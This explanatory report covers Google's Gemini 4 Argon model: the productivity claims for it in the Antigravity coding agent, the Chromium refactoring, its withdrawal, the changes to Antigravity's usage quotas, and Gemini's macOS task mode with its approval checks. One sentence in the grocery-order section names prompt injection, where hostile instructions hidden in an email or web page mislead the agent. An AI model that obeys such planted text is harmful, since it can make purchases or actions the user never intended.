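| | Submissions | Rollbacks | Share rolled back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Argon | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% |
| With Argon, if the number of rollbacks fell by a third | 1,350 | 20 | 1.5% |
| With Argon, if the rate of rollbacks fell by a third | 1,350 | 27 | 2.0% |

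Under the first reading, each submission became half as likely to be rolled back. Under the second, the total number of rollbacks barely changed. The example also depends on Google having counted only rollbacks of agents' work, which isn't certain.

Timing could also make the figure look better than it is. Some faults are found weeks after a change goes in, so a short trial of a new model misses some of its rollbacks. A fair comparison would track old and new submissions for the same number of days.

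Google reports that submissions rose while rollbacks fell. If its numbers are right, its engineers accepted more of the agents' work and had to undo less, which counts against the worry that coding agents produce more code of lower quality. This is good evidence that Argon was useful inside Google, where the engineers are skilled and the tests are extensive, but much weaker evidence that a small company with few tests would gain 35%.

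There seems to be no independent measurement of Argon's performance in Antigravity that could settle the matter. In the guide by Copes, a programmer with an Ultra subscription, an agent builds a running-speed calculator from an empty folder. The guide is good evidence of how the app works, but it doesn't compare models. Argon's independent benchmark scores come from tests outside Antigravity.

A convincing test would be simple to design. Researchers could take 100 real programming jobs, randomly assign each to Argon or another model in the same version of Antigravity, and have reviewers judge the results without knowing which model did the work. The researchers would also need to record how long people spent on corrections, since long repairs can cancel out the time saved by a fast agent.

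### The Chromium refactoring

In Google's most ambitious example, the Chrome team used Argon to separate two parts of Chromium, the open-source project that the Chrome browser is built on. The code that handles web pages had become entangled with a legacy folder of browser features, which contains about 6 million of Chromium's about 40 million lines of code.

This kind of work is called refactoring, which means improving a program's structure without changing what it does. The structure can affect users. For example, if the code for a web page calls a function in the features folder to find out which tab the page belongs to, the page can't exist without a tab. To show the page in a side panel, the browser has to close it and load it again, and the user may lose a half-written message.

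To separate the two, a programmer has to find every such call and replace it with one that works for any container, whether tab, panel or window. Each replacement is fairly easy, but there are many of them, and any one could break a distant part of the browser.

An agent is well suited to refactoring. It can search the whole codebase, make the same kind of edit many times, and run the existing tests after each one. Because refactoring should leave the program's behaviour unchanged, a failed test is a clear sign of a mistake. This check isn't available when designing a new feature, because there are no tests for it yet.

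Google's figure of 6 million lines is the size of the folder, not the amount of code Argon rewrote. iMagazine reports that Argon edited hundreds of files over several weeks. That is still a large job, but the number of edited files describes its scale much better than the folder's line count.

Google also said that the team had completed months of refactoring in weeks. The months are an estimate, because nobody did the same job without Argon, and such estimates are often too high or too low. It is also unclear how many engineers took part. If ten people spent those weeks directing agents and checking their edits, the saving in labour was smaller than the saving in time.

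Chrome's users had not yet seen the benefits when Google published the case. Google said the new structure will let live pages move between tabs, side panels and floating windows without reloading, and will eliminate a category of crashes. Crash reports from the finished feature would be a good test of the prediction about crashes.

Despite these gaps, the Chromium case is stronger evidence than the productivity figures. It concerns a specific piece of work in a demanding codebase, and outsiders can inspect the code because Chromium is open source. It shows that experienced engineers with good tests could use Argon for a job lasting weeks. But it is a single success that Google chose to publish, so it doesn't show how often such jobs fail.

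The same launch post contains smaller results with clearer baselines, although Google did not tie them to Antigravity. Argon sped up Gemma 4 E2B, one of Google's small open models, from about 37,900 to more than 108,000 tokens per second on Nvidia A100 chips, without changing its output. It also made xTB, a program for modelling molecules, 2.3 times as fast at predicting three-dimensional structures. The xTB changes went into the project's public code on GitHub, so chemists can run the old and new versions and compare them.

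### How Argon left the model selector

Argon was available in Antigravity for only about seven weeks. Varun Mohan, the head of Antigravity (Schneider, 2026), announced at 10:19 p.m. California time on 30 November (6:19 a.m. UTC on 1 December) that Google had removed Argon and the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash from the model selector.

According to EconoTimes' *Antigravity Quotas Reset as Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon Exit* (2026), the purpose was to simplify the choice of models and direct resources to preferred ones such as Gemini 4 Neon. Google also reset every user's quota that night.

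The explanation is plausible. Neon was newer, scored higher and cost API customers less per token. It makes sense to retire a large model that has a cheaper and better successor, because running it ties up expensive chips. Argon's introductory API prices ended the same day, but Mohan's announcement did not connect the two events.

Users who relied on Argon had to select another model. This takes a few seconds, but checking whether everything still works can take much longer. Models differ in how literally they follow instructions, how often they ask for help and how they use tools. A prompt that a programmer has refined over several weeks to stop Argon from editing too many files may make Neon too cautious.

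Repeating a few finished jobs with the new model and comparing the results is a sensible check before giving it a long job. Scheduled tasks need particular care because they run unattended. A half-finished job also loses the benefit of Argon's cache when the model changes.

After its removal from Antigravity, Argon was still available through the API at December's higher rates, although Google's automatic routing may soon end that access too.

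Google had announced six months' free access to Antigravity for scientists as part of Argon's launch, but even a scientist who started on the first day would have had Argon for less than a third of that time. The scientists kept their access to Antigravity, and Neon was probably an improvement for most of them, but the change was a problem for anyone midway through a study that depended on using a single model.

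Antigravity's users can't count on any model remaining available, which matters most for long projects. The Chromium work took several weeks, and a similar project that began in early November would have lost access to its model before finishing. Teams can protect themselves by keeping their instructions, tests and plans in the project's own files, where the next model can read them.

### Cloud agents and 5 million weekly users

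Antigravity kept growing after Argon's departure. On 5 December, Mohan announced that it had reached 5 million weekly active users, and Google reset quotas again to mark the occasion. Faisal (2026), in *Google's Antigravity Hits 5 Million Weekly Users as Gemini Quota Resets*, adds that the number of daily users had risen by more than 60%, a figure Google had shared a day earlier. It is unclear how long this increase took, so the growth rate can't be calculated.

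Google was also moving more of the work to the cloud. TecStudio's *Google Antigravity chega a 5 milhões de usuários semanais* (2026) reports new features for remote agents, which run on a server instead of the user's computer. *Google Antigravity ultrapassa 5 milhões de usuários semanais* (Fraga, 2026) lists additions including teams of agents, the `/swarm` command and a connection to GitHub, where many developers store their code.

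A remote agent runs in the cloud, so it can continue a long job even if the developer's laptop runs out of power. With Remote Control, a developer can supervise an agent from a phone, but the job still depends on the laptop staying on. Several remote agents can also work at once without slowing down the developer's machine, which makes the cloud well suited to a swarm.

A cloud agent needs the GitHub connection because it can't access files on the developer's laptop. It gets a copy of the project from GitHub and sends its changes back there for review. Working remotely also changes the risks, since the agent can't delete the developer's personal files but may have access to code that a whole team shares. It also can't easily test a program that depends on equipment in the developer's office.

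Google had experience with this approach from Jules, an earlier coding agent that it merged into Antigravity in October, as Faisal notes. Jules copied a project from GitHub to a cloud machine, worked on it there and returned the changes for review.

Some of Antigravity's growth may have come from the merger, if Jules's users moved across. The total also includes people on free plans and people who prefer Claude or GPT models, and a weekly active user could be anyone who opened the app once. The five million figure is therefore a good indication of Antigravity's reach, but not of how many people trust an agent with an overnight job.

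## Weekly quotas in Antigravity

Every Antigravity plan has a quota for model use, so an agent can work overnight only if its user's quota lasts that long. Google limits paying subscribers' use per five-hour window and per week, and publishes neither limit. It changed the rules several times in 2026, and most of the changes either caused complaints or followed them.

### How the two limits work together

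Antigravity counts everything an agent does against both the five-hour and weekly allowances. When the five-hour allowance runs out, the user waits for it to refill in the next window. It stops refilling if the weekly allowance runs out, and the user must then wait until a new week begins.

The weekly limit takes precedence. Someone who has used up their weekly quota can't continue, possibly for days, even if they have used only half of the current window's quota. This is usually why a countdown shows days when the user expected hours. Agentpedia's *Antigravity Quota*, an independent guide to Google's rules as they stood on 30 October, mentions forum reports of timers of five to seven days.

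The five-hour window keeps one person from using a large share of Google's chips at a busy moment, while the weekly limit caps each subscriber's total cost to Google. A programmer who works in the afternoons will mostly notice the window, but someone who runs agents day and night will reach the weekly limit.

### Why Google counts work instead of prompts

The delivery-fee repair and the 200-step job described earlier can each start with a single prompt, but the long job costs hundreds of times more, even with caching. If Google counted prompts, both jobs would use the same share of a subscriber's quota, and Google would have to set the limit low enough that it could afford subscribers who sent only very large jobs.

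Google's *Plans* tied the limits during Antigravity's first public preview to the amount of work the agent did, so users could send many more requests if they were simple. Li's *Gemini app now has compute-based usage limits* reported that Google made the same argument in May 2026, when it replaced the Gemini app's daily prompt limits with limits based on computing use.

The drawback is that users can't tell in advance how much quota a prompt will use, because the agent decides how many files to read and how often to rerun the tests. Even a short trial can be misleading, because early steps use less input than later ones. In the 200-step example, the first 20 steps account for only about 2.5% of the input cost. If quota use follows API prices, a programmer who sees those steps use 1% of the weekly quota might expect the whole job to use 10%, when it would use about 40%.

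Google has not published its quota formula. A version that circulated among users in March counted input, output and thinking tokens, as well as tool calls, but Agentpedia labels it unverified.

### The rules for each plan

These were the rules when Argon was in Antigravity.

| Plan | Refill | Weekly limit | Can use paid credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and Google AI Plus | Weekly | Lowest | No |
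| Google AI Pro | Every five hours until the weekly limit | Higher | Yes |
| Google AI Ultra 5x | Every five hours until the weekly limit | Five times the Pro quota | Yes |
| Google AI Ultra 20x | Every five hours until the weekly limit | 20 times the Pro quota | Yes |

In December, Faisal gave the same rules for free, Plus and Pro users. Ultra's weekly limit almost certainly still applies, although Faisal's summary leaves it out. Google's documentation listed one in October, and Ultra subscribers were complaining about theirs in December. The five-hour limit may have changed for them, as some subscribers say it no longer stops their work.

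Antigravity gives Gemini models a separate allowance from Claude and GPT models, so a programmer who has used up the weekly allowance on Claude can still use Gemini. The model selector shows the five-hour and weekly meters for each group.

The Ultra multipliers may not cover both groups. Google's help page promises Ultra subscribers five or 20 times the Pro quota in Antigravity and mentions no exception. But in *Google AI Ultra Max 20x Quota Issue*, a July 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, someone replied that the multiplier applies only to Google's own models. This fits the original complaint, in which a subscriber reported that one agent had used about 20% of the weekly Claude and GPT quota in an hour, while hours of work on Gemini had barely reduced the Gemini quota. If the reply is right, a subscriber who mostly uses Claude pays five or ten times the Pro price for roughly the Pro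 allowance.

Pro and Ultra subscribers who use up their quota can pay for more usage with prepaid AI credits from Google One. Agentpedia's *Pricing Guide* lists packs of 2,500, 5,000 and 20,000 credits. In March, users reported a price of about one cent per credit. Antigravity always uses the included quota first and then charges credits at the model's standard API price. Buying credits doesn't refill the quota or make it reset sooner.

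At Argon's introductory rates, the 200-call job that cost $10.80 through the API would have used about 1,080 credits, so the smallest pack would have covered two such jobs. The user chooses beforehand whether an agent that runs out of quota stops (the "Never" overage setting) or continues on credits until the balance is gone ("Always"). With "Always", the credits can run out overnight without anyone noticing.

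### A worked example: an agent left running overnight

In early 2026, an Antigravity user reported having 60% of the weekly quota left after exhausting two five-hour windows. At 20% per window, five full windows would use it up. The report predates Argon and concerned a Claude model.

How long a window's allowance lasts depends on the work. The blog post *Antigravity limits* describes a Pro subscriber who reached the limit in January after about two hours of heavy use of Claude Opus 4.5. Suppose an agent works at that pace, starts at 6 p.m. on a Monday with full allowances, and resumes automatically after each refill.

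| Time | What the agent does | Weekly quota left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 6 p.m. to 8 p.m. | Works until the window's allowance is gone | 80% |
| 8 p.m. to 11 p.m. | Waits | 80% |
| 11 p.m. to 1 a.m. | Works | 60% |
| 1 a.m. to 4 a.m. | Waits | 60% |
| 4 a.m. to 6 a.m. | Works | 40% |
| 6 a.m. to 8 a.m. | Waits | 40% |

When the programmer returns at 8 a.m., the agent has worked for six of the 14 hours and used 60% of the weekly quota. If the programmer doesn't use Antigravity during the day and restarts the agent at 6 p.m., the quota runs out at 1 a.m. on Wednesday and there is no refill at 4 a.m. Google's documentation does not specify whether the week starts with first use or on a fixed day. If it runs for seven days from first use, the agent can start work again on Monday at 6 p.m., after a wait of five days and 17 hours.

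An agent that needs someone to restart it after each refill would stop at 8 p.m. and do only two hours of work that night. The pauses may also waste quota, because the cached history may be gone after a three-hour wait.

Running several agents at once uses up the window's quota sooner. Another subscriber in the July thread used to run eight agents on Claude Opus 4.6 for two and a half hours in one window, a total of 20 agent-hours. After moving from a company account to a personal plan, they could run three agents for 45 minutes, or two and a quarter agent-hours. They also expected five sessions to use up the week's Claude quota.

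The weekly quota for a Gemini model such as Argon may cover fewer than five full windows. *Tokenomics for Ultra*, a forum post from July, reports that a subscriber used 77% of the weekly Gemini quota in two two-hour sessions, with plenty left in the five-hour allowance. At least one session must have used 38.5% or more of the weekly quota without exhausting its five-hour window, so the weekly quota covered fewer than 2.6 full windows. At that pace, an agent would use up the weekly quota in a little over five hours of work, and the job in the example could run out before midnight on Monday.

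Other estimates vary widely. Agentpedia's pacing advice assumes about five windows per week, but the unofficial unit counts in the same guide, 250 per window and 2,800 per week on Pro, imply about 11. The estimates cover different plans, models and months, and Google changed the limits in between. For a user planning to leave an agent running overnight, checking both meters after a typical session is more reliable than using any of these estimates.

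### From five-hour refills to weekly limits

During the first preview in November 2025, Antigravity was free and everyone's quota refilled every five hours. On 5 December, Google (2025) kept the five-hour refills for Pro and Ultra subscribers, with higher limits, and moved free users to a larger weekly allowance. Google said the weekly allowance would make free users less likely to hit a limit quickly mid-project.

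*Antigravity limits* quotes a January 2026 announcement in which Google said it would introduce weekly limits for all models and that these would affect only a minority of Pro subscribers. Ultra subscribers were exempt. Many Pro subscribers still thought the long lockouts that followed were a fault. On 9 February, Google's Abhijit Pramanik confirmed on the developer forum that the limits were deliberate, according to AIScroll's *Gemini Usage Cutback Controversy*. By the time AIScroll reported this, the forum thread about lockouts had 288 comments.

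VibeCodeHQ's *Google Antigravity's New Rate Limits Are Frustrating Developers* reports that Google announced on 11 March that subscribers could spend AI credits in Antigravity. According to Agentpedia's timeline, which draws on forum threads and press reports, Google replaced Pro's five-hour refills with weekly ones at the start of the month and restored them on 13 March. AIScroll's *Antigravity Partially Rolls Back Usage Limits After User Backlash* adds that the restoration covered Gemini models but left Claude on weekly refills. PiunikaWeb reported that Google's plans page then described a refill every five hours until the subscriber reaches the weekly limit, which is still the rule for Pro.

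### When Ultra gained a weekly limit

Google gave Ultra subscribers a weekly limit in late March 2026, and changed its plans page to match on about 28 March.

Earlier sources consistently describe Ultra as exempt from weekly limits. Google exempted the plan in its January announcement, and Pramanik repeated the exemption on 9 February. A user in the forum thread *I found an old official Google document* pointed to an archived copy of the plans page from about 12 February, which promised "no weekly rate limits". PiunikaWeb found the exemption still on the page in March.

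The limit seems to have taken effect shortly before the page changed. In *[Ultra] Why is “No weekly rate limit” no longer true?*, a subscriber asked why Claude models showed a refill more than two days away when the plan promised one every five hours. According to the thread's last reply, from 28 March, Google changed the description that day to "Highest weekly rate limits". Another thread from the end of the month, *Google just stealth-capped Ultra with a weekly limit*, complains that there was still no announcement.

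In April, some subscribers were still unsure whether a weekly limit existed. *AI Ultra advertises a 5-hour quota reset with no weekly cap* asked Google to clarify, since the product's behaviour didn't match the advertising. Ultra cost $250 a month at the time.

### Two threefold increases in May

In May 2026, Google split Ultra into its current two tiers. It added the 5x plan at $100 a month and cut the price of the 20x plan from $250 to $200, according to Li.

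At about the same time, Pro subscribers noticed tighter limits and complained. Varun Mohan, the head of Antigravity, responded by tripling the Gemini limits on all paid Antigravity plans and resetting everyone's weekly quota. Less than 48 hours later, Google tripled the weekly Gemini quotas again, with another reset. Android Authority's *Google gives Antigravity users another major Gemini quota boost* (2026) reports that the two increases raised the limits to nine times those that had caused the complaints.

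Several users said the increased limits were still lower than those before the cut. If they were right, Google had reduced the quota by more than eight-ninths and then restored part of it. The increases applied only to Gemini models in Antigravity, so they didn't help people who used Claude there or Gemini elsewhere.

Mohan said that usage had jumped after the first increase and that many people still feared using up a week's allowance in a couple of sessions. The subscriber in *Tokenomics for Ultra* came close to doing so two months later.

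### Argon's use of quota in October

There seem to be no detailed public accounts of how quickly Argon used up subscribers' quota in October. If Google deducted quota in proportion to API prices, the 200-call job would have used about a fifth less quota on Argon than on Gemini 3.1 Pro, because it cost about a fifth less at the introductory rates. But Argon may have used more tokens for the same work, which could easily have cancelled the difference.

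After Google removed Argon from the model selector, subscribers also complained that they had to use models that consumed more tokens, according to *Google AI Ultra users cry foul over 40% cut to usage limits* (McNeal, 2026). They cited Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google had opened to Ultra subscribers on 10 November. *Google Broadens Gemini 4 Carbon Access With Researcher Program* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Google itself says Carbon uses more tokens than Argon for extended reasoning. Neon was also available, though, and its API price per token was lower than Argon's.

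### Resets and better caching

A quota reset refills every subscriber's weekly allowance once. It restores only what they have used, so a subscriber who has used the whole allowance gets a full week's worth back, while one with 90% left gets 10%. If Google instead triples the weekly quota, a subscriber can do three times as much work every week from then on.

Google reset Antigravity's quotas often in the second half of 2026. By Faisal's count, the reset on 5 December was the 19th since May, and it came less than five days after the one on 1 December. Faisal puts the typical gap at about six days, which would mean around five resets in November. But 19 resets since May average one every 10 to 12 days, so some earlier gaps must have been much longer.

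With these resets, a heavy user who emptied the weekly quota just before 1 December, again before 5 December and once more afterwards could use three weekly allowances in little more than a week. But Google has never committed to a schedule, so users can't plan an overnight job around the next reset. The December milestone reset covered only Gemini models, and Google said nothing about Claude or GPT.

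Frequent resets make changes in the underlying limit harder to notice. A reset returns the meter to 100% even if the allowance has shrunk, and EconoTimes notes that the 1 December announcement did not give the size of the refreshed allowance.

Google also says better caching for Neon lets users do more within the same quota. It first put the gain at 22% and later at 28%. A 28% gain means each job uses about 22% less quota. Unlike a reset, this benefit lasts as long as the better caching stays in place. The gain depends on the job, and an agent with a long, stable history should benefit much more than one that starts fresh for every task.

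### The reported cut in December

Within days of the 1 December reset, Ultra subscribers reported that their weekly quota had shrunk by about 40%. The figure comes from one subscriber who had tracked use before and after the reset in units based on API prices. McNeal reports that the weekly allowance on the 20x plan fell from about 2,200 units to nearly 1,300, and that the 5x allowance was 325 after the reset. The two new figures are consistent with the four-to-one ratio between the plans.

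Google has neither confirmed nor explained a cut. Faisal (2026), in *Google AI Ultra Users Report a 40% Cut to Weekly Limits*, found similar accounts in several Reddit threads from people whose allowance had once lasted the week but now ran out days early. Something probably changed, but a smaller allowance may not fully explain these reports.

Carbon's introductory discount ended on 30 November. If Google deducts quota at API prices, the same work on Carbon would use more of the weekly quota from 1 December, even if the allowance stayed the same. It is unclear whether the subscriber's units accounted for the new prices. The loss of Argon and the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash could also have pushed people towards more expensive models. Some users blamed Google's background safety checks, which they said counted against their limits, as TechRadar's *‘It is unacceptable’* also reports.

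If both the 40% cut and Google's caching figure are right, caching would make up for less than half of the cut. A Neon user on Ultra could do about 77% as much work per week as before, because the remaining 60% of the quota would cover 28% more work than it used to.

The same subscriber found that the five-hour limit no longer stopped work. It had previously kept a single task from using more than 20% to 30% of the weekly quota, which implies that three to five full windows would use up the quota. Now the limit apparently only smooths the load on Google's servers.

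Without the pauses, the agent in the worked example could run overnight for ten hours and finish far more by morning, but it would use up the week's quota by 4 a.m. on Tuesday. If the quota were 40% smaller, it would run out at midnight. An agent stuck in a loop could use up the quota just as fast, whereas the old limit would have stopped it at 8 p.m.

### Users' complaints and Google's reasons

Most of the complaints are about undisclosed quotas and unannounced changes more than the limits themselves. In *Silent Update TODAY*, a thread about Ultra's new weekly limit, a subscriber reported using up the quota after 10 to 15 substantial prompts on Claude Opus 4.6. The subscriber, whose software serves about 100 construction inspection companies in Turkey, asked Google to publish the quotas and announce changes in advance. Others in the thread said they had moved to Claude Code or Codex.

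Pro subscribers often described lockouts that seemed to have no cause. One said on Reddit that their Gemini quota had run out after two days without using Antigravity, according to PiunikaWeb. In *Pro subscription quota limit 7 days*, a user waited a week for a refill and then saw another week added to the timer. The weekly limit explains many long waits, but not a quota that runs out without use. If these reports are accurate, they point to faults in the quota system or its display.

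In its replies, Google mostly restated the rules. In *Google AI Pro in Antigravity is showing a baseline quota refresh*, rajan.chaudhary reported a wait of several days as a likely fault. The reply was that a weekly quota runs alongside the five-hour refills. Google support told the Ultra subscriber in the July thread that the account was working correctly and suggested paying for credits.

Pramanik cited fair access and platform stability as Google's reasons for the limits. Google's early plans page said the limits depended mainly on available capacity and were there to prevent abuse. These reasons are credible because a subscription has a fixed price, but one person with a team of agents can use as much computing as hundreds of people asking short questions. Without a limit, the heaviest users would slow the service for everyone or drive up its price.

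These reasons also fit Google's claim that the first weekly limits affected only a minority of Pro subscribers. Forum threads attract people with problems, so they can't show how common lockouts were. But the affected minority probably included many of the people who left agents to work on long jobs, which is the use Google advertises for Antigravity.

Capacity is a weaker excuse for keeping the amounts secret. Capacity changes from month to month, so Google may not want to promise a fixed number of tokens, but it could still publish a guaranteed minimum and give notice before lowering it. Google has met one of the users' demands. In April, *AI Ultra advertises a 5-hour quota reset with no weekly cap* complained that Antigravity showed only one meter, whereas Claude Code showed use for both the window and the week. By October, Antigravity showed both. The meters give percentages, which help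 users pace their use this week but don't show whether next week's allowance will be the same size.

Users who reach a limit must wait, change to a model in the other group, buy credits or move to a higher plan. Google doesn't allow subscribers to automate switching between accounts or to access Antigravity through third-party tools, and it may suspend those who do.

### Free top-tier access for scientists

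At Argon's launch, Google offered scientists 10,000 free six-month places, and it chooses which applicants get them. EconoTimes reports that the offer covered both models when Carbon became more widely available in November.

If the tier matches Ultra 20x, each place is worth about $1,200 at the list price, and all 10,000 are worth about $12 million. Google's actual cost depends on how much computing the scientists use. Twenty times the Pro quota is a substantial gift to a laboratory that wants to run long simulations or analyse large datasets, but this tier also has a weekly limit, which Google can change during the six months.

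## The Gemini app for macOS

The Gemini app is Google's general-purpose chatbot. In October 2026, Google made two kinds of agent easy to access from the app's chat window on the Mac: Antigravity, for writing software, and tasks mode, for everyday jobs such as sorting files or ordering groceries. Tasks mode lets Gemini keep working after the user has left the computer.

### What changed in October

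Google released the Mac app in April 2026 as a free chat window that opens over other programs with a keyboard shortcut. According to its *Release Notes* (2026), Google added Gemini Spark, an agent that carries out tasks for the user, to the app on 30 June. Users opened Spark from its own entry in the sidebar.

*Gemini 'Task' redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app* (Li, 2026) describes the October design, which has "Chat" and "Task" buttons above the prompt box. "Task" is Spark under a new name. Ultra subscribers had already been using the same agent on their Macs for more than three months, so Tasks mode was less new than some launch coverage suggested.

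The redesign also combines chats and tasks in one history. HelenTech's *Gemini アプリに「チャット」と「タスク」の切り替えが追加* reports that the app on a phone in Japan had filters for tasks still running and tasks needing the user's review. These help someone who has started several tasks see which ones need a response.

Google introduced the new buttons gradually. Kerns (2026), in *Assigning tasks to Gemini just got a little easier*, found them on Android and iOS but not yet on the web. In late October, Google's help page still directed Mac users to Spark in the sidebar. By December, Google's *Download Gemini for desktop* described the Task switch as part of the desktop app.

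### From a chat to a coding session

Li (2026) reports in *Google Antigravity is now built into Gemini app for macOS* that Google built Antigravity, previously a separate program on the Mac, into the Gemini app on 13 October. According to Riley, the coding interface runs inside the app, so users can turn a chat into a coding session without switching programs. Google's download page describes the feature more modestly, as a way to open Antigravity in one click.

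Suppose the treasurer of a tennis club asks Gemini how to find members who haven't paid this year. In a chat, Gemini can write a short script, but the treasurer has to save it, run it and paste any errors back. In a coding session, an Antigravity agent can create the script file, run it on the membership list and correct its own errors.

It is unclear how much of the chat carries over into the coding session. The treasurer should therefore restate the important points at the start, such as which column holds the payment dates and that the agent must not change the original list.

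### The Windows version

Google launched a Gemini app for Windows in September, but the October announcement did not mention a Windows version of the Antigravity feature. In early December, the Windows app still had fewer features than the Mac app.

| Feature | Mac | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a chat with a keyboard shortcut | Yes | Yes |
| Opening Antigravity from the app | Yes | No |
| Dictating text into other programs | Yes | No |
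| Sharing what is on the screen | Yes | Not yet |
| Tasks that use files on the computer | Yes | Not yet |

Google's download page doesn't mark the Task switch itself as Mac-only, so Windows users may now have it for jobs that don't need local files. Programmers on Windows lose little, because they can still use the separate Antigravity app. The Mac app needs macOS 15 or later and an Apple chip, which rules out Macs with Intel processors.

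### Files, programs and permissions

A user can share a window with Gemini by pressing both Command keys. Gemini then receives only what is visible in that window. The user has to turn on Accessibility for Gemini in the Mac's privacy settings to let it read a whole web page or every file in a shared folder, according to Google's *Gemini for macOS*. Screen analysis also needs the Screen Recording permission, according to an April guide by MacHow2.

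The macOS Accessibility permission lets a program read and operate other programs, and the user can't limit it to particular ones. In May, before Spark reached the Mac, 9to5Google expected Google to use this permission to control the mouse and keyboard.

The Gemini app may offer its own, finer control over which programs Gemini can operate. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini's next desktop upgrade could let it handle tasks across your apps*, describes a September test version with lists of allowed and blocked programs. If a user has these lists, it makes sense to allow the file manager and the spreadsheet program and block anything connected to a bank.

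Google's examples of local work include sorting all the PDFs in the Downloads folder and turning invoices into a budget spreadsheet. According to AppleInsider's *Google's Gemini Spark for macOS will work on your local Mac files*, Google insists that Spark opens only the files the user permits.

Web browsing requires separate permission. Chrome asks the user before it first connects to Spark, and Spark asks again before each task that involves browsing. In the user's own Chrome, Gemini can open every site the user is signed in to. If the user agrees, it can also sign in to other sites with saved passwords.

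### How a task runs

Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* explains the process in detail. With the October buttons, a task goes as follows.

1. The user switches from Chat to Task, describes the goal and attaches any files Gemini will need.
2. Gemini shows what it plans to do. A panel lists the completed, current and planned steps, as well as the files Gemini has read or changed. The user can add or change instructions while the task is running.
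3. Gemini works through the steps, using connected apps, a browser, files on the Mac or a remote computer that can run code.
4. Before certain actions, Gemini pauses for approval. If the user isn't looking at the task, a notification explains what it needs.
5. The finished task stays in the history. If Gemini has changed something in Google's office programs, its confirmation includes a link to the item so that the user can reverse the change.

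If Gemini is using Chrome on the Mac, the computer has to stay awake and Chrome has to keep running while the user is away. If the user closes the Mac, Gemini may switch to a remote browser on Google's servers, where the task can continue.

The switch can delay a task because the remote browser doesn't share the Mac's sign-ins. If a site requires a password, the task stops until the user takes over. A task that needs files on the Mac also can't simply move to Google's servers. Google's claim that Gemini can work "even when you're not at your computer" is most accurate for tasks that use connected apps or public websites.

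A user who is away from the Mac can also send it instructions from another device. Google added this feature in July, according to its *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026).

Gemini is designed to ask for approval before it sends a message, changes the user's data, buys something, submits a web form or signs in to a site with a Google account. It may ask the user to take control of the browser to enter passwords and payment details. Google says on its download page that users can approve "every action" with one tap, but on its help page it promises approval only for certain actions. Gemini can read an email or put an item in a basket without asking.

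The stop button in Chrome's side panel ends only the browsing, and Gemini may then try to continue the task with the remote browser or another tool. To cancel the whole task, the user has to click the stop button in Spark's text box.

A user can have up to 15 tasks running at once, and tasks count towards the Gemini app's usage limits. Tasks can also run on a schedule or in response to an event, such as a delayed flight. A scheduled task doesn't start if 15 tasks are already running. Google advises against scheduling anything sensitive, because a user who is offline may be unable to stop a mistake.

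### Countries and plans

The Mac app is free and available wherever Google offers Gemini. Argon was limited to Pro and Ultra subscribers, and tasks mode required a subscription and was unavailable in some countries.

Google first offered Spark to testers and Ultra subscribers in the United States. On 17 June, it began extending the agent to most other countries, and on 14 July it added several more, including Japan, Canada and India. Pro subscribers in the United States began getting access on 16 July. By October, Pro subscribers in Japan had it too.

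The excluded countries were the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Nigeria and those in the European Economic Area (the European Union, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Under these rules, a Pro subscriber in Berlin could chat with Argon in October but couldn't give Gemini a task.

Connected apps can have narrower limits. Google's connections to the grocery-delivery service Instacart and the restaurant-booking service OpenTable worked only in US English when they were introduced in May. A subscriber in Tokyo could therefore have tasks mode but be unable to use it for groceries.

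### A grocery order from start to finish

By Argon's release, Gemini had more than 40 connected apps, including Adobe, Shopify, Instacart and OpenTable. Users could add others by entering a server address. A connected app lets Gemini use a service directly instead of navigating its website.

Suppose a user in Chicago is cooking for six. The user switches to Task and asks for the ingredients for a vegetable lasagne from Instacart, delivered on Saturday afternoon, for at most $60. The order is hypothetical, but the checks come from Google's help page.

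Gemini searches Gmail for the guests' replies and finds that one guest can't eat nuts. The user's calendar shows an appointment until three o'clock, so Gemini looks for a delivery after that. It then writes a shopping list and fills a basket.

The recipe needs one pound of mozzarella, but Gemini adds four one-pound packs at $7 each, bringing the basket to $75 instead of $54. The user hasn't paid yet and can still change the basket.

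Gemini asks the user to review and confirm the order before buying. The user should compare the quantities, total, address and delivery time with the original request. Here the $75 total is over the limit, which makes the extra cheese easy to spot. Without a limit, that total might look reasonable for six people.

If the site asks for a card number, the user should take control of the browser and enter it on the page. Google warns against typing payment details into the task's conversation.

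The confirmation is useful only if the user reads it. Someone who gets the request on a phone during a meeting may approve it with one tap without checking the basket. Google also states that its safeguards don't guarantee protection against every risk. One of those risks is prompt injection, in which hostile instructions hidden in an email or web page mislead the agent. A payment card with a low spending limit gives some protection that doesn't depend on Gemini.

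An OpenTable reservation for the wrong date could also cost the user money, even though it isn't a purchase, because some restaurants charge guests who don't turn up. The help page doesn't list restaurant bookings among the actions that need approval, although some may count as submitting a form. A user can ask Gemini to show the date, time and cancellation terms before it books.

### How Argon answers in the app

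Google said Argon answers "more directly with less hedging" in the app and repeats itself only when it needs to. Users should also see more frequent progress updates on longer jobs. According to Oberoi, Google also promised fewer clichés and said Argon follows instructions about style better than any earlier Gemini model. A user who wants formal emails and casual social media posts should have to repeat those preferences less often.

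More frequent progress reports are useful because the user can correct mistakes during a task. If Gemini reports that it is looking for a Sunday delivery, the user can ask for a different day before Gemini fills the basket.

Less hedging is a more mixed benefit because it makes the model's errors harder to notice. "The groceries will arrive by four" is easier to read than a paragraph of qualifications, but it is misleading if the shop has only estimated the time. Google's description of the style includes no measure of whether Argon's confidence matches its accuracy.

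Oberoi wrote on the day of the release that the claims and test results were Google's own and that users would have to see whether they held up. The headline of TechRadar's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon just landed in the Gemini model picker* called the model "incredibly smart" but suggested it might not affect readers much. That is plausible for someone who mostly asks short questions, which older models already answered well. No independent test seems to compare Argon's hedging or progress reports in the app with those of earlier models.

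### Which model the app uses now

The app has a menu of models, so different users may be using different ones. Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a Google post, first seen on 3 December, that describes Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon as available across Google's AI products. The post doesn't name Argon. Neon is open to Pro and Ultra subscribers and is the most likely replacement for Argon in everyday use, but it is unclear which model the app selects by default or whether Argon is still in the menu.

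Coding sessions should offer the same models as Antigravity's own menu, which lost Argon at the end of November. It is also unclear which model carries out tasks, so a user can't assume it is the one selected for chat.

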